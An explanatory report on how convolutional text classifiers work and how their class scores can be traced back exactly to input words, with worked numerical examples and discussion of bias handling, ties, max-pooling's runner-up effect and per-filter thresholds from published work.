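# Tracing a convolutional text classifier's predictions back to input words

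## How a convolutional text classifier works and what it means to explain its output

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative, news stories by topic, or court judgments by how they treat an earlier case. A convolutional neural network (CNN) does this by comparing every short run of words in a text with a set of learned patterns, keeping the best match for each pattern, and combining those matches into one score per category. The network is small by current standards, and nearly all of its arithmetic is multiplication and addition, so it should be possible to identify which words in a document contributed to a given score. People who build or use classifiers want to know this to find the cause of an error or decide whether to trust a prediction. Researchers have proposed several methods for identifying these words, and their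 results do not always agree.

### From a sentence to a class score

The first step replaces each word with a word vector, a list of d numbers learned from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used lists of 300 numbers that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Words used in similar ways can have opposite meanings, so the nearest neighbour of "bad" in those vectors was "good" until further training on film reviews changed it to "terrible".

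Write the vectors of a text of n words as w_1, …, w_n. An n-gram is a run of consecutive words of some fixed length ℓ, and joining the vectors of its words end to end gives one long vector for the i-th n-gram:

u_i = [w_i; …; w_(i+ℓ−1)]

A filter is a set of weights, one for every number in u_i. To score an n-gram, the network multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. For filter j, with weights f_j, the score is

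F_ij = ⟨u_i, f_j⟩

The same filter slides along the whole text and scores every n-gram. This is called a one-dimensional convolution because the filter moves in only one direction, whereas an image filter moves across and down. This notation comes from *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018). Many implementations also add a constant, the filter's bias, to each score. The bias is the same for every n-gram, so it cannot change which one scores highest, and Jacovi and colleagues leave it out of the formula.

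Next comes max-pooling, which keeps only a filter's highest score over the whole text. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces the result with zero if it is negative:

p_j = ReLU(max_i F_ij)

This number is called the filter's pooled value, and the n-gram that produced it is called the winning n-gram. Kim applies the non-linear step before taking the maximum. With ReLU the order makes no difference, because ReLU never puts a lower score above a higher one.

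The last part, the classification head, turns the m pooled values into class scores. In the usual design it is linear: a table of weights W, with one row per class, and one constant b_k for each class. The class scores are Wp + b, which for class k means

s_k = Σ_j W_kj p_j + b_k

Finally the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, by dividing exp(s_k) by the total of exp(s) over all classes.

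A small invented example illustrates all of this. The review is "a dull plot but great acting", and each word vector has two entries: a = (0, −1), dull = (−2, 1), plot = (0, 1), but = (1, 0), great = (3, 0), acting = (1, 1). Three filters each cover two words. Filter 1 has weights (1, 0) for the first word and (0, 1) for the second, filter 2 has (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and filter 3 has (−1, −1) and (1, 0). The filters have no biases. Filter 1's score for "great acting" is 3×1 + 0×0 + 1×0 + 1×1 = 4, and the other scores are calculated the same way.

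| N-gram | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dull | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| dull plot | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| plot but | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| but great | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| great acting | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Pooled value | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the head's weights for the class "positive" are 1, −1 and 1, with a constant of 0.5, and its weights for "negative" are −0.5, 1 and 0, with no constant. The positive score is 4 − 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, and the negative score is −2 + 3 + 0 = 1. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08, so the classifier labels the review positive.

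Real models differ mainly in size and in using filters of several lengths side by side. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works through an example with an 11-word sentence and six numbers per word, where filters of different widths produce nine pooled values and the head reduces those to two class scores. Kim used 300 filters, 100 each for runs of three, four and five words. The head receives the same number of pooled values whatever the length of the text, so one network can handle both a tweet and a long article.

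### Where the design came from and where it is still in use

Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, built the architecture to label words, not whole texts. One of their tasks was semantic role labelling, working out what part a phrase plays in relation to a verb (who did it, what they did it to). A window around the word being labelled was not enough, since the verb might fall outside it. So they ran the filters over the full sentence, and then had to reduce a varying number of outputs to a fixed number. They took the maximum instead of the average because, they reasoned, most words in a sentence have no influence on the role of any given word.

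Kim used a convolutional network with a single layer of filters and a linear head to classify sentences, and describes it as a slight variant of Collobert and colleagues' model. Kim's model improved on the best published results on four of seven tasks. The linear head makes the model simpler and its output easier to explain. Collobert and colleagues had put a further hidden layer after the pooling in their role-labelling network, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that the extra layer makes it much harder to say what each pooled value contributes to each class.

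Transformers, networks that relate the words of a text to one another across its whole length, now dominate text classification. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) presents the choice for production systems as one between transformers trained for the task and prompted large language models. Convolutional classifiers are still used where computing power is limited. In *Towards Intelligent Legal Document Analysis* (2026), Hossain, Das and colleagues report that one sorted case law with 97.26% accuracy, against 97.12% for the transformer BERT, and ran more than 13 times as fast. The accuracy gap amounts to about nine documents in a test set of some 6,250, so the two are effectively tied on that measure. Convolutional classifiers also serve as a baseline for medical text, as in *Diagnosis of sleep-disordered breathing using few-shot learning*, and as small models for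 research. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all 33,732 parameters of one directly, without seeing any articles, and the resulting classifier sorted news stories with 83.9% accuracy.

The small size of these networks limits how much context they can use. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, recommends them for short texts and notes that they miss dependencies between distant words. For example, a filter three words wide cannot connect a "not" to an adjective it negates ten words later.

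### What counts as an explanation

In this report, an explanation is an attribution, a set of numbers that measure how much each input word contributed to a class score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its inputs. They distinguish it from interpretability, a property of a whole model, and from causal analysis, which studies how the prediction would change if someone intervened on an input. Most attribution methods support causal conclusions only under further assumptions, which authors seldom state.

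Every attribution explains the score of one class, called the target class, which need not be the class the model predicted. In the example, reversing the signs of the explanation for "positive" would not correctly explain the score for "negative". The pooled value from "great acting" adds 4 to the positive score but subtracts only 2 from the negative score, and the pooled value from "but great" does not affect the negative score.

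Explanations normally account for the class score rather than the probability. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, start from the score before softmax, and Sarpong and Commey define the problem the same way. The score suits this purpose because it is a plain sum over filters and can be divided into parts. A class's probability depends on the scores of all classes, so the probability of "positive" can rise merely because the score for "negative" fell.

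An attribution can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, or by its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating these two qualities, which much earlier work had conflated. They illustrate the difference with a fictional system that colours the words of a text to show which ones mattered. The system colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would soon do better at their own task, because sensible-looking colours go with correct predictions, but the colours would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its outputs. This is harmless in a toy system, but Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will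 reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

Readers' approval of an explanation is therefore no evidence that it is faithful. A reader who sees "great" highlighted in a positive review will approve, even if no filter in the network responded to the word. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement of explanations from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude human labels of the right answer, because a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes too. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

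Their definition doesn't specify how to measure faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a testable version. They define faithfulness relative to a model, a set of permitted changes to the input or to the model's internal values, and a tolerance. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires its numbers to predict, within the tolerance, how each permitted change affects the output. If "great" has a contribution of 2, removing it should lower the score by about 2. The second, validity, requires the changed inputs to be of a kind the model was trained on, since otherwise the result shows only how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Madsen and colleagues use the definition to argue for language models trained from the start to meet both conditions, so it is not a neutral standard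 for older networks, most of which were never trained on text with a word blanked out. Under this definition, faithfulness depends on which changes are permitted, so two attributions can disagree and both be faithful if each predicts the effects of a different kind of change.

Assigning one number to each word also assumes that words contribute separately to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and do not endorse it in general. A one-layer CNN with a linear head comes unusually close to satisfying it. Once the n-grams selected by max pooling are fixed, each pooled value above zero is a sum of terms that each involve one word, and the class score is a weighted sum of the pooled values. However, changing one word may cause max pooling to select a different n-gram, and then the old terms no longer describe the new score.

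### Why methods for images do not simply carry over

Much of the work on explaining neural networks began with images, where a researcher can project a filter back into image space and look at it. Jacovi and colleagues note that such techniques assume a continuous input. Brightening a pixel slightly still leaves a valid image, but words are discrete, and a small change to the vector for "dull" usually produces a vector that matches no word. A method that measures the effect of such changes therefore describes inputs that don't correspond to any text.

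Each word enters the network as a vector of many numbers, but a reader wants a single number per word. Arras and colleagues calculate a contribution for each dimension of a word's vector and add these together. The sum can be positive or negative, so a word can count for or against the target class, and contributions of opposite sign within one word cancel. They compare this method with sensitivity analysis, which squares the slope of the class score in each dimension. Its results are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that supports a class from one that opposes it.

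Pooling in image networks has served mainly to make the output tolerant of small distortions, whereas in a text classifier it runs over the whole document and discards most of the filter scores. In the example, it kept three of the fifteen scores. With Kim's 300 filters, the winning n-grams can cover at most 1,200 words, so in a court judgment of 10,000 words at least 8,800 add nothing to any class score. Pooling also discards the position of a winning phrase and the number of times it occurs, so a review that repeats "great acting" five times gets the same pooled value from it as a review that has it once.

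This makes explanation easier in one respect, because the search for responsible words can begin with the short list of n-grams that the filters kept. Jacovi and colleagues write that n-grams no filter kept do not influence the decision. That is true of the sum the network computed, but it may not hold when asking what would have happened with different words. A word such as "not" can lower an n-gram's score so much that the filter keeps another n-gram instead. The word then adds nothing to the class score, yet the score might have been different without it.

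### The main families of method

Several methods fit the definition of attribution, and Sarpong and Commey argue that none is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, across six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (a value of 1 would mean identical rankings). There are four main approaches for convolutional text classifiers. Exact tracing, as in the backtracking method of Ce and Tie, traces each pooled value back to the n-gram that produced it and divides the value among that n-gram's words. Relevance propagation passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, under rules meant to keep the total constant. Gradient methods calculate how steeply the class score changes as the word vectors change. Deletion methods remove words, rerun the classifier and record the difference.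 Researchers also use deletion to test attributions from the other approaches.

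## Tracing a class score back to words through pooling and convolution

In a one-layer network with a linear head, the saved intermediate values are enough to divide a class score exactly among the words. This works because, once we know the n-grams selected by max pooling, the score is a weighted sum of single-word terms plus constants.

To split an n-gram's score among its words, Jacovi and colleagues divide the filter into slots, one for each position in the n-gram. A word's slot contribution is the dot product of its vector and the weights in its slot. One of their networks classified a complaint about an electronic product as negative, and a filter for the negative class selected "a bad product", with slot contributions of −0.45, 3.08 and 1.32. These add up to 3.95. Most of that score came from "bad", while "a" lowered it slightly.

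### The procedure

For a target class k, the trace takes five steps:

1. Take the head's weights for class k, W_k1 to W_km.
2. Multiply each weight by the pooled value of its filter. The products, together with the constant b_k, add up to the class score.
3. For each filter with a pooled value above zero, find the position i_j where its winning n-gram starts.
4. Split the winning n-gram's score into slot contributions and multiply each one by W_kj.
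5. For each word in the text, add up what it received from all the filters.

Write f_j(r) for the weights in slot r of filter j. The word at position t then receives

R_t = Σ_j W_kj ⟨w_t, f_j(t − i_j + 1)⟩

where the sum runs over the filters that have a positive pooled value and a winning n-gram containing position t. If filter j has a bias β_j, the whole class score is

s_k = Σ_t R_t + Σ_j W_kj β_j + b_k

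with the second sum running over the filters with a positive pooled value. The two sides are equal apart from rounding, so a programmer can check an implementation by adding up its output. The trace is also cheap. Slot contributions do not depend on the class, so explaining another class requires only a different row of head weights.

Some of the score may come from padding markers rather than words. Programs often add these markers to the ends of a text so that filters can reach its first and last words, and the markers can have their own vectors. In another example from Jacovi and colleagues, a filter's winning n-gram was two padding markers followed by "my", and the markers contributed 2.35 of the 2.51 points. A trace that shows only words would omit most of that filter's contribution.

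### A worked example

The review "great cast good songs dull plot" contains two phrases of praise, "great cast" and "good songs", that compete in the same filter's pooling step. The word vectors are great = (2, 0), good = (1.5, 0) and dull = (−2, 0), while cast, songs and plot are all (0, 1). Filter A has weights (1, 0) in its first slot and (0, 0.5) in its second. Filter B has (−1, 0) and (0, 0.5). There are no biases, and the positive score is 1.2A − 1.0B.

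| N-gram | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| great cast | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| cast good | 0 | 0 |
| good songs | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| songs dull | 0 | 0 |
| dull plot | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Pooled value | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The positive score is 1.2 × 2.5 − 1.0 × 2.5 = 0.5. Filter A, whose winning n-gram is "great cast", adds 3.0 to this score. The slot contribution of "great" is 2×1 + 0×0 = 2, and that of "cast" is 0×0 + 1×0.5 = 0.5. Multiplying these by the head weight of 1.2 gives 2.4 for "great" and 0.6 for "cast".

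Filter B subtracts 2.5 from the class score, and its winning n-gram is "dull plot". The slot contributions are (−2)×(−1) = 2 for "dull" and 0.5 for "plot". Multiplying by the head weight of −1.0 gives −2.0 and −0.5. "Good" and "songs" are in neither winning n-gram, so they receive 0. The word contributions sum to 2.4 + 0.6 − 2.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which matches the class score.

"Cast" and "plot" have the same vector and occupy the same slot position, but one counts for the positive class and the other against it. They differ only in which filter selected them. Each number therefore applies to a word in its place in this text. Averaging the numbers over many texts to build a dictionary of positive and negative words would mix different uses.

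### The runner-up effect

The 2.4 for "great" could naturally be read as the amount the score would fall without the word. The table below compares the trace with the effect of setting each word's vector to zero in turn.

| Word | Trace | Change in score when the word is zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| great | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| cast | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| good | 0 | 0 |
| songs | 0 | 0 |
| dull | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| plot | −0.5 | +0.5 |

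The trace correctly predicts the effect of removing each word except "great". Without "great", the n-gram "great cast" scores 0.5 on filter A, so pooling selects "good songs", which scores 2.0. The pooled value drops from 2.5 to 2.0, and the class score drops by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. According to the trace, "great" matters four times as much as "cast", but removing either one lowers the class score by the same amount.

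In general, suppose a word has a positive slot contribution c in a filter's winning n-gram, and the best of the other n-grams scores r once the word is removed. If r is not negative, the pooled value p falls by c or p − r, whichever is smaller. Removing one word therefore can't lower p by more than the gap between the winner and the runner-up. For "dull", the next best n-grams on filter B score 0, so this limit doesn't reduce the drop, and the trace is exactly right.

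By contrast, both methods make "good" look irrelevant, because the trace assigns it 0 and zeroing it alone doesn't change the score. Yet zeroing "great" and "good" together lowers the score by 2.4, four times as much as zeroing "great" alone. Detecting this requires removing words in combination, as methods based on Shapley values do.

The trace still accurately describes the sum the network computed. It is faithful, as Madsen and colleagues define the term, to any change that leaves the same n-grams winning. Shrinking the vector of "great" by a tenth lowers the score by 0.24, exactly a tenth of 2.4. The score keeps falling in proportion until the vector has shrunk by a quarter. At that point "great cast" and "good songs" tie, and further shrinking has no effect. Someone debugging a classifier could record each filter's runner-up as well as its winner, because a small gap between them suggests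 that the traced value overstates the effect of removal.

Indirect evidence suggests that lower-ranked n-grams often carry useful information. In *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, Madasu and Rao (2019) built networks like Kim's that kept each filter's second-highest score, or a lower one, instead of the highest. Accuracy rose and fell with no consistent pattern as they moved down the ranking, and they concluded that a high filter score does not necessarily mean an important feature. The result supports a narrower conclusion about the trace, because a network that keeps the second-highest score can learn filters suited to that rule. It suggests that texts often contain several usable cues, so a lower-ranked n-gram could replace the top one. It does not show how often this happens in an ordinary max-pooling network.

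### Published versions of the trace

Researchers were tracing pooled values back to words before the method had a standard name. In *Classifying Relations by Ranking with Convolutional Neural Networks*, dos Santos, Xiang and Zhou (2015) trained a network to identify how two nouns in a sentence are related, for example that an introduction is a component of a book. The network had 1,000 filters, each three words wide. They traced every pooled value to the three-word run that produced it, then added up each run's contributions to the class score.

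Their trace ends at the three-word run because the network applies the hyperbolic tangent function, tanh, where Jacovi and colleagues use ReLU. Tanh preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change which run scores highest, but it prevents an exact split of the score between words. If filter A used tanh, "great cast" would score tanh(2.5), about 0.99, while the two words' separate scores, tanh(2) and tanh(0.5), would add up to about 1.43. ReLU avoids this problem because it leaves positive scores unchanged.

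Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, traced the class score all the way back to single words. Their network has filters for runs of two to six words. For each of 50 features, it keeps only the highest score across all five lengths, whereas Kim's network pools each filter separately. The filters for different lengths have different biases, so in this network a bias can affect which n-gram is kept.

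They divide the explanation into two calculations. The first, convolution attribution, works out what share of an n-gram's score came from each word:

share of a word = slot contribution / (filter score − bias)

The shares within an n-gram add up to 1. If the denominator is close to zero, the method gives each of the n words a share of 1/n instead.

The other calculation, n-gram feature analysis, measures how much each n-gram adds to each class's score. It keeps an n-gram's feature values only where they equal the maximum over the text, sets the rest to zero, and multiplies by the head's weights, leaving out the head's constant. The method then multiplies these amounts by the words' shares and sums over features and n-grams to get one value per word and class. In the worked example, "great" has a share of 2/2.5 = 0.8 in a filter that adds 3.0, so it receives 2.4. Without biases or ties, the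 method of Cheng and colleagues gives the same answer as the exact trace, unless a winning n-gram's score is so close to zero that the method switches to equal shares.

For long texts, the network classifies each sentence separately and then averages the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to sentences with a high top score. This raised accuracy on the 20 Newsgroups collection of forum posts from 83.4% to 85.6%. But changing one word can alter both its sentence's probabilities and that sentence's weight in the average. The trace still divides each sentence's class score exactly, but it does not divide the document's final probability.

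Cheng and colleagues' evidence that their explanations work consists of case studies. One set uses TREC, a collection of questions labelled by the type of answer they require, such as a number, a person or a location. They compared their word values with attention weights, which some networks use to decide how much each word counts. They found the attention weights vague and their own values better at picking out the words related to the right category. However, the attention weights came from a different network, a recurrent one, so the two sets of highlights explain different models. The comparison is also based on how sensible the highlights look, so it assesses their plausibility.

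The other case comes from 13,525 pieces of Chinese customer feedback about taxi services, in seven categories. One question about the taxi company Didi was "What exactly is Didi's intelligent scheduling mode?" The characters for "intelligent" counted towards the technology brand category, those for "scheduling mode" towards matters related to drivers, and the whole phrase towards products and services. The trace can therefore show different parts of a sentence supporting different classes, which is useful. Cheng and colleagues call most of the learned associations reasonable, which again is a judgement about plausibility.

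They also use the word values to search for training examples that might explain a prediction. The method keeps the words with positive values for a class, replaces the others with blanks, and looks for training texts that fit the resulting pattern. Their network classified "how long would it take to get from earth to mars?" as asking for a number, with more than 99% confidence. The pattern for that class was "how long", and the search returned training questions such as how long a savings bond takes to mature. The network also gave the entity class a probability below 1%, based partly on "it take to". For that class, the search found "what does it take to become a lawyer?", which is labeled as an entity question in the training data.

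Cheng and colleagues suggest using such searches to find training examples that teach a model the wrong pattern. The search is a good way to find candidates, but a matching example may not have caused the behaviour. Checking that would require retraining the network without the example, and they report no such experiment. They also do not test whether the word values are faithful, for instance by removing highlighted words and measuring the change in the score.

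Peng and Bao (2020), in *An Analysis Method for Interpretability of CNN Text Classification Model*, describe a method they call backtracking analysis, which works backwards from a prediction and displays the results as diagrams. They intend it for tasks in which each text belongs to one of several classes and for tasks in which a text can have several labels. They illustrate it on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB) and conclude that it can analyse the model effectively. The evidence described in the abstract is illustrative, and the abstract does not mention a faithfulness test. The article presents its results under the heading "Visual Analysis of Experimental Results".

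A related patent application, Jilin University's *Interpretability analysis method based on CNN text classification model* (2021), lists both of them among its inventors. It describes a program that classifies a text and then works backwards to find how much each dimension of each token (a word or other unit of text) contributed to the result. The program puts these values in an "importance vector matrix" and graphs them. The exact trace can produce the same kind of matrix, because a slot contribution is a sum of products, one for each dimension of the word vector. Keeping the products separate is of little use to a reader, since individual dimensions seldom have a recognisable meaning. The application's abstract does not report a test of faithfulness either.

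### Three ways to handle a filter's bias

The worked example has no biases, but many real filters do. A bias does not depend on the words, so there is no obvious word to credit with it. Suppose the two words of a winning n-gram have slot contributions of 1.1 and −1.0, the filter's bias is 2.4, and the head weight is 1. The pooled value is then 2.5, and the three treatments divide it as follows.

| Treatment | First word | Second word | Bias |
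|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bias separate | 1.1 | −1.0 | 2.4 |
| Rescale the words to absorb it | 27.5 | −25 | none |
| Split it equally | 2.3 | 0.2 | none |

All three rows add up to 2.5. The rescaled values come from the method of Cheng and colleagues, which excludes the bias when calculating the shares but then divides up the full score, including the bias. The words' contributions add up to only 0.1, so their shares are 11 and −10, and multiplying by 2.5 gives 27.5 and −25. These values grow as the sum of the slot contributions shrinks, until the method switches to equal shares and gives each word 1.25.

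Rescaling can also reverse signs. If the slot contributions are −0.6 and −0.4 and the bias is 2, both words lower the filter's score, which ends up at 1. Their shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so rescaling gives both words positive values, and a reader would wrongly conclude that they activated the filter.

Equal splitting comes from work on relevance propagation. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) divide a unit's bias equally among its inputs and say they do this for convenience. In the example, each word receives an extra 1.2. Equal splitting cannot produce enormous values, but it turns the second word's −1.0 into 0.2, and a word with an all-zero vector would still receive 1.2.

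Keeping the bias separate matches the effect of removing words, as long as pooling still selects the same n-gram. Zeroing the first word lowers the filter's score by 1.1, zeroing the second raises it by 1.0, and zeroing both lowers it by 0.1. The other two treatments predict a fall of 2.5 when both words are removed, even though the bias would remain. Jacovi and colleagues mention that the bias can conveniently be treated as an extra "bias word" attached to every n-gram. An explanation can then list it beside the real words.

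The same separation is possible in larger networks. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the output of any ReLU network equals a sum of terms for its inputs and terms for its biases. One argument for assigning the bias terms to inputs in deep networks comes from an experiment cited in the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), in which an image classifier using only its bias terms achieved more than 30% accuracy on a task with 100 classes. This is possible because the input determines which ReLUs are active, and therefore how much each bias contributes to the output. The argument is weaker for a one-layer text classifier, where a filter's bias adds a fixed amount to the class score, or nothing if the pooled value is zero.

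### Where the exact trace stops

The trace leads back to the vectors the filters received, which may represent more than single words. In *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024) applied filters to vectors from BERT, a transformer that adjusts each word's vector to the surrounding text. They used the network to find phrases associated with outcomes such as the censorship of social media posts. They point out that a phrase's vectors contain information from outside the phrase. If "great" has a high slot contribution in such a network, some of that contribution may come from a word at the other end of the sentence.

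The same caution applies to *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which uses ReLU, max-pooling and a linear head to detect false statements in text from a large language model. Its inputs are the language model's internal vectors, one per token. Each filter covers a single token, so every pooled value traces back to one token and doesn't need to be split between slots. But that token's vector also reflects the text before it, so the evidence the detector found there may have come from earlier tokens.

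The simple trace also stops working if the head has a hidden layer, because that layer mixes the pooled values and applies another non-linear function before the head computes the class scores. Relevance propagation has rules for this case.

Stacked convolutions cause a similar difficulty lower down. The second layer's filters read outputs that each already combine several words, so one word can reach a pooled value by several routes. Each word's contribution can still be tracked exactly if every non-linear step either passes a value on unchanged or blocks it, as ReLU and max-pooling do. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Feature Dimensionality Augmentation Analysis Method for CNN*, demonstrated this on image networks. They replace each input number with a long vector that has a position reserved for that input, then run the network on these vectors, so every intermediate result includes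 how much each input contributed to it. The method can be slow. Analysing 10,000 small images took 8 seconds with a simple seven-layer network, but 4 hours and 50 minutes with the much larger VGG16.

Pan and colleagues then tested the values by deleting pixels. With VGG16, accuracy fell to as low as 20.21% when they deleted the pixels with the highest values first, and to as low as 46.35% when they started with the lowest. The difference suggests that the values carry information about what the network used. But the lowest values are negative, which means those pixels counted against the explained class. According to the trace, removing them should have raised that class's score, yet accuracy still fell by 43.2 percentage points. This may be partly because images with missing pixels are unlike those the network was trained on. Deletion also changes which units are active, much as removing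 "great" changes the winning n-gram, so the original contributions no longer apply.

Tied maxima are a problem even in the simplest network. Any phrase that occurs twice gets exactly the same filter score both times, so ties are common in real text. If the example review ended with a second "great cast", the pooled values and the class score would stay the same, but filter A would have two winning n-grams. According to the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, its *torch.amax* function divides the gradient equally between tied values, while its ordinary max function, applied along one dimension, sends all of it to a single position. A trace that follows the first rule gives each "great" 1.2, and one that follows the second gives 2.4 to one "great" and nothing to the other. The formula of Cheng and colleagues keeps the full value for every tied n-gram, so both receive 2.4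 and the word values add up to 3.5, although the class score is still 0.5.

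## What filters respond to and which traced phrases matter

Max-pooling keeps one n-gram for every filter, even when the text contains nothing the filter learned to detect. A filter that responds to complaints still has a highest-scoring n-gram in a glowing review. If that score is above zero, the exact trace lists the n-gram. A trace through 300 filters can therefore include many phrases that don't match what their filters learned to detect.

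Jacovi and colleagues call these n-grams accidental, and those that won with a high score deliberate. The classification head receives only the pooled values, not the words, so it can distinguish the two kinds only by the size of the value. Jacovi and colleagues assume that each filter has a threshold below which values carry no useful information about the class.

### Setting a threshold for each filter

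To find the thresholds, they first give each filter a class identity, the class for which the head gives it the largest weight:

c_j = argmax_k W_kj

In the review "a dull plot but great acting", filter 2 had a weight of −1 for the positive class and 1 for the negative class, so its class identity is negative.

Next, they run the classifier on many texts. For each text they record the filter's pooled value and whether the predicted class matches the filter's class identity. The purity of a threshold t is the share of matches among the texts that reach it:

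purity(t) = (texts with p_j ≥ t and predicted class c_j) / (texts with p_j ≥ t)

The filter's threshold is the lowest value with a purity of at least 0.75, a level chosen by experiment. Here is an invented example with eight reviews and a filter whose class identity is positive.

| Pooled value | Predicted class | Purity with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | positive | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2.8 | positive | 2/2 = 1.00 |
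| 2.5 | negative | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 2.2 | positive | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 1.4 | negative | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 1.0 | positive | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 0.8 | negative | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| 0.3 | negative | 4/8 = 0.50 |

The threshold is 2.2, and an explanation would show this filter's phrase only for the top four reviews. The network classified one of those four as negative.

### Does the network need the values below the threshold?

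Jacovi and colleagues trained networks on three collections of reviews, each split evenly between positive and negative. MR has about 10,000 short film reviews, Elec has 225,000 reviews of electronic products, and Yelp has 598,000 reviews of businesses. The networks were small, with 50-dimensional word vectors and 10 or 50 filters that read n-grams of two to four words.

They then replaced the ReLU in a trained network with a function that keeps a pooled value if it reaches the filter's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. On MR, this removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. They report similar results on Elec. One MR filter lost 99.99% of its values, so the network effectively ran without it, with no loss of accuracy.

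This is better evidence than purity alone because it changes the network and observes the result. But accuracy can stay the same while individual predictions change, so counting the changed predictions would test more directly whether the remaining phrases explain what the original network did. The filters may also duplicate one another, in which case the network could lose many values, large or small, without much harm. Removing 44% of the values at random would show how much of the result comes from this duplication.

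### An explained review

For illustration, Jacovi and colleagues trained a network with only ten filters on Elec. It classified the earlier complaint containing "a bad product" as negative. The customer had also written that the product wasn't loud and that its lights didn't work. The table lists all ten winning n-grams and their scores, each the sum of the published slot contributions.

| Class identity | Winning n-gram | Score | Reaches threshold |
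|---|---|---|---|
| negative | did n't work | 4.83 | yes |
| negative | a bad product | 3.95 | yes |
| positive | work overall a | 3.59 | no |
| negative | was not loud | 3.04 | no |
| negative | sucked was not | 2.89 | yes |
| positive | overall a bad | 2.77 | no |
| negative | lights did n't | 2.42 | no |
| positive | product sucked was | 2.27 | no |
| positive | (padding) (padding) this | 2.19 | no |
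| negative | (padding) this product | 1.74 | no |

Applying thresholds reduces the explanation from ten phrases to three. Each filter has its own threshold, so "work overall a" drops out even though it scores higher than "sucked was not". Without the thresholds, the explanation would list "overall a bad" and "product sucked was" as evidence for the positive class.

The shorter list is easier to read, but it no longer adds up to the class score. The four positive filters had pooled values totalling 10.82, and the unmodified network multiplied each value by a head weight and included the result in the score. This could still fit the threshold experiment if a filter's accidental values are similar from text to text, because they would then act like a constant that shifts the score without helping to distinguish texts. Comparing each pooled value with the filter's average over many texts would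 test this. If it holds, an explanation could report the accidental part as a single background amount beside the biases, and the total would still be exact.

### Filters do not each detect one kind of phrase

The n-grams in real text that score highest on a filter almost never have a high contribution in every slot, and on average they score 30% below the best possible n-grams. Jacovi and colleagues found this when they tested the common description of each filter as specialising in one family of closely related n-grams, such as "had no issues" and "had zero issues". A filter's score is a sum over slots, so the best possible n-gram takes the highest-scoring word for each slot. For one Elec filter, the top n-gram in real text was "poorly designed junk", at 7.31, while "poorly displaying landfill" would score 10.28.

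Part of the gap comes from words whose slot contributions mean little. In a filter for praise, "crt" (an old type of screen) contributes 2.1 in the first slot, more than "still" does in the filter's top phrase, "still working perfect". Jacovi and colleagues explain that the pooling step rarely selects an n-gram with "crt" in that slot, so the word's score there is essentially random. They suggest that someone could exploit such words to mislead a classifier, but leave this for future work.

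They also proposed that one filter can detect several families of phrase, each relying on different slots. They took the n-grams that passed a filter's threshold and grouped them by slot contributions using mean shift clustering, which does not need the number of groups in advance. For one positive filter in the Yelp network, the n-grams formed two groups. The larger, with 83% of the n-grams, included phrases like "was super intriguing" (slot contributions of 1.01, 3.16 and 5.84). The smaller, with 17%, included phrases like "go wrong when" (3.97, 4.12 and −0.4).

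The filter treats "go wrong" as praise because Yelp reviewers overwhelmingly use it in phrases like "can't go wrong". But the filter is only three words wide, and its winning n-gram, "go wrong when", leaves out "can't". A trace would give "go" and "wrong" large positive values and give "can't" nothing from this filter. That trace describes the filter accurately, even though it looks like an error. It also reveals a real weakness in the classifier, because the filter would give "go wrong when" the same score in a complaint that "things go wrong when it gets busy".

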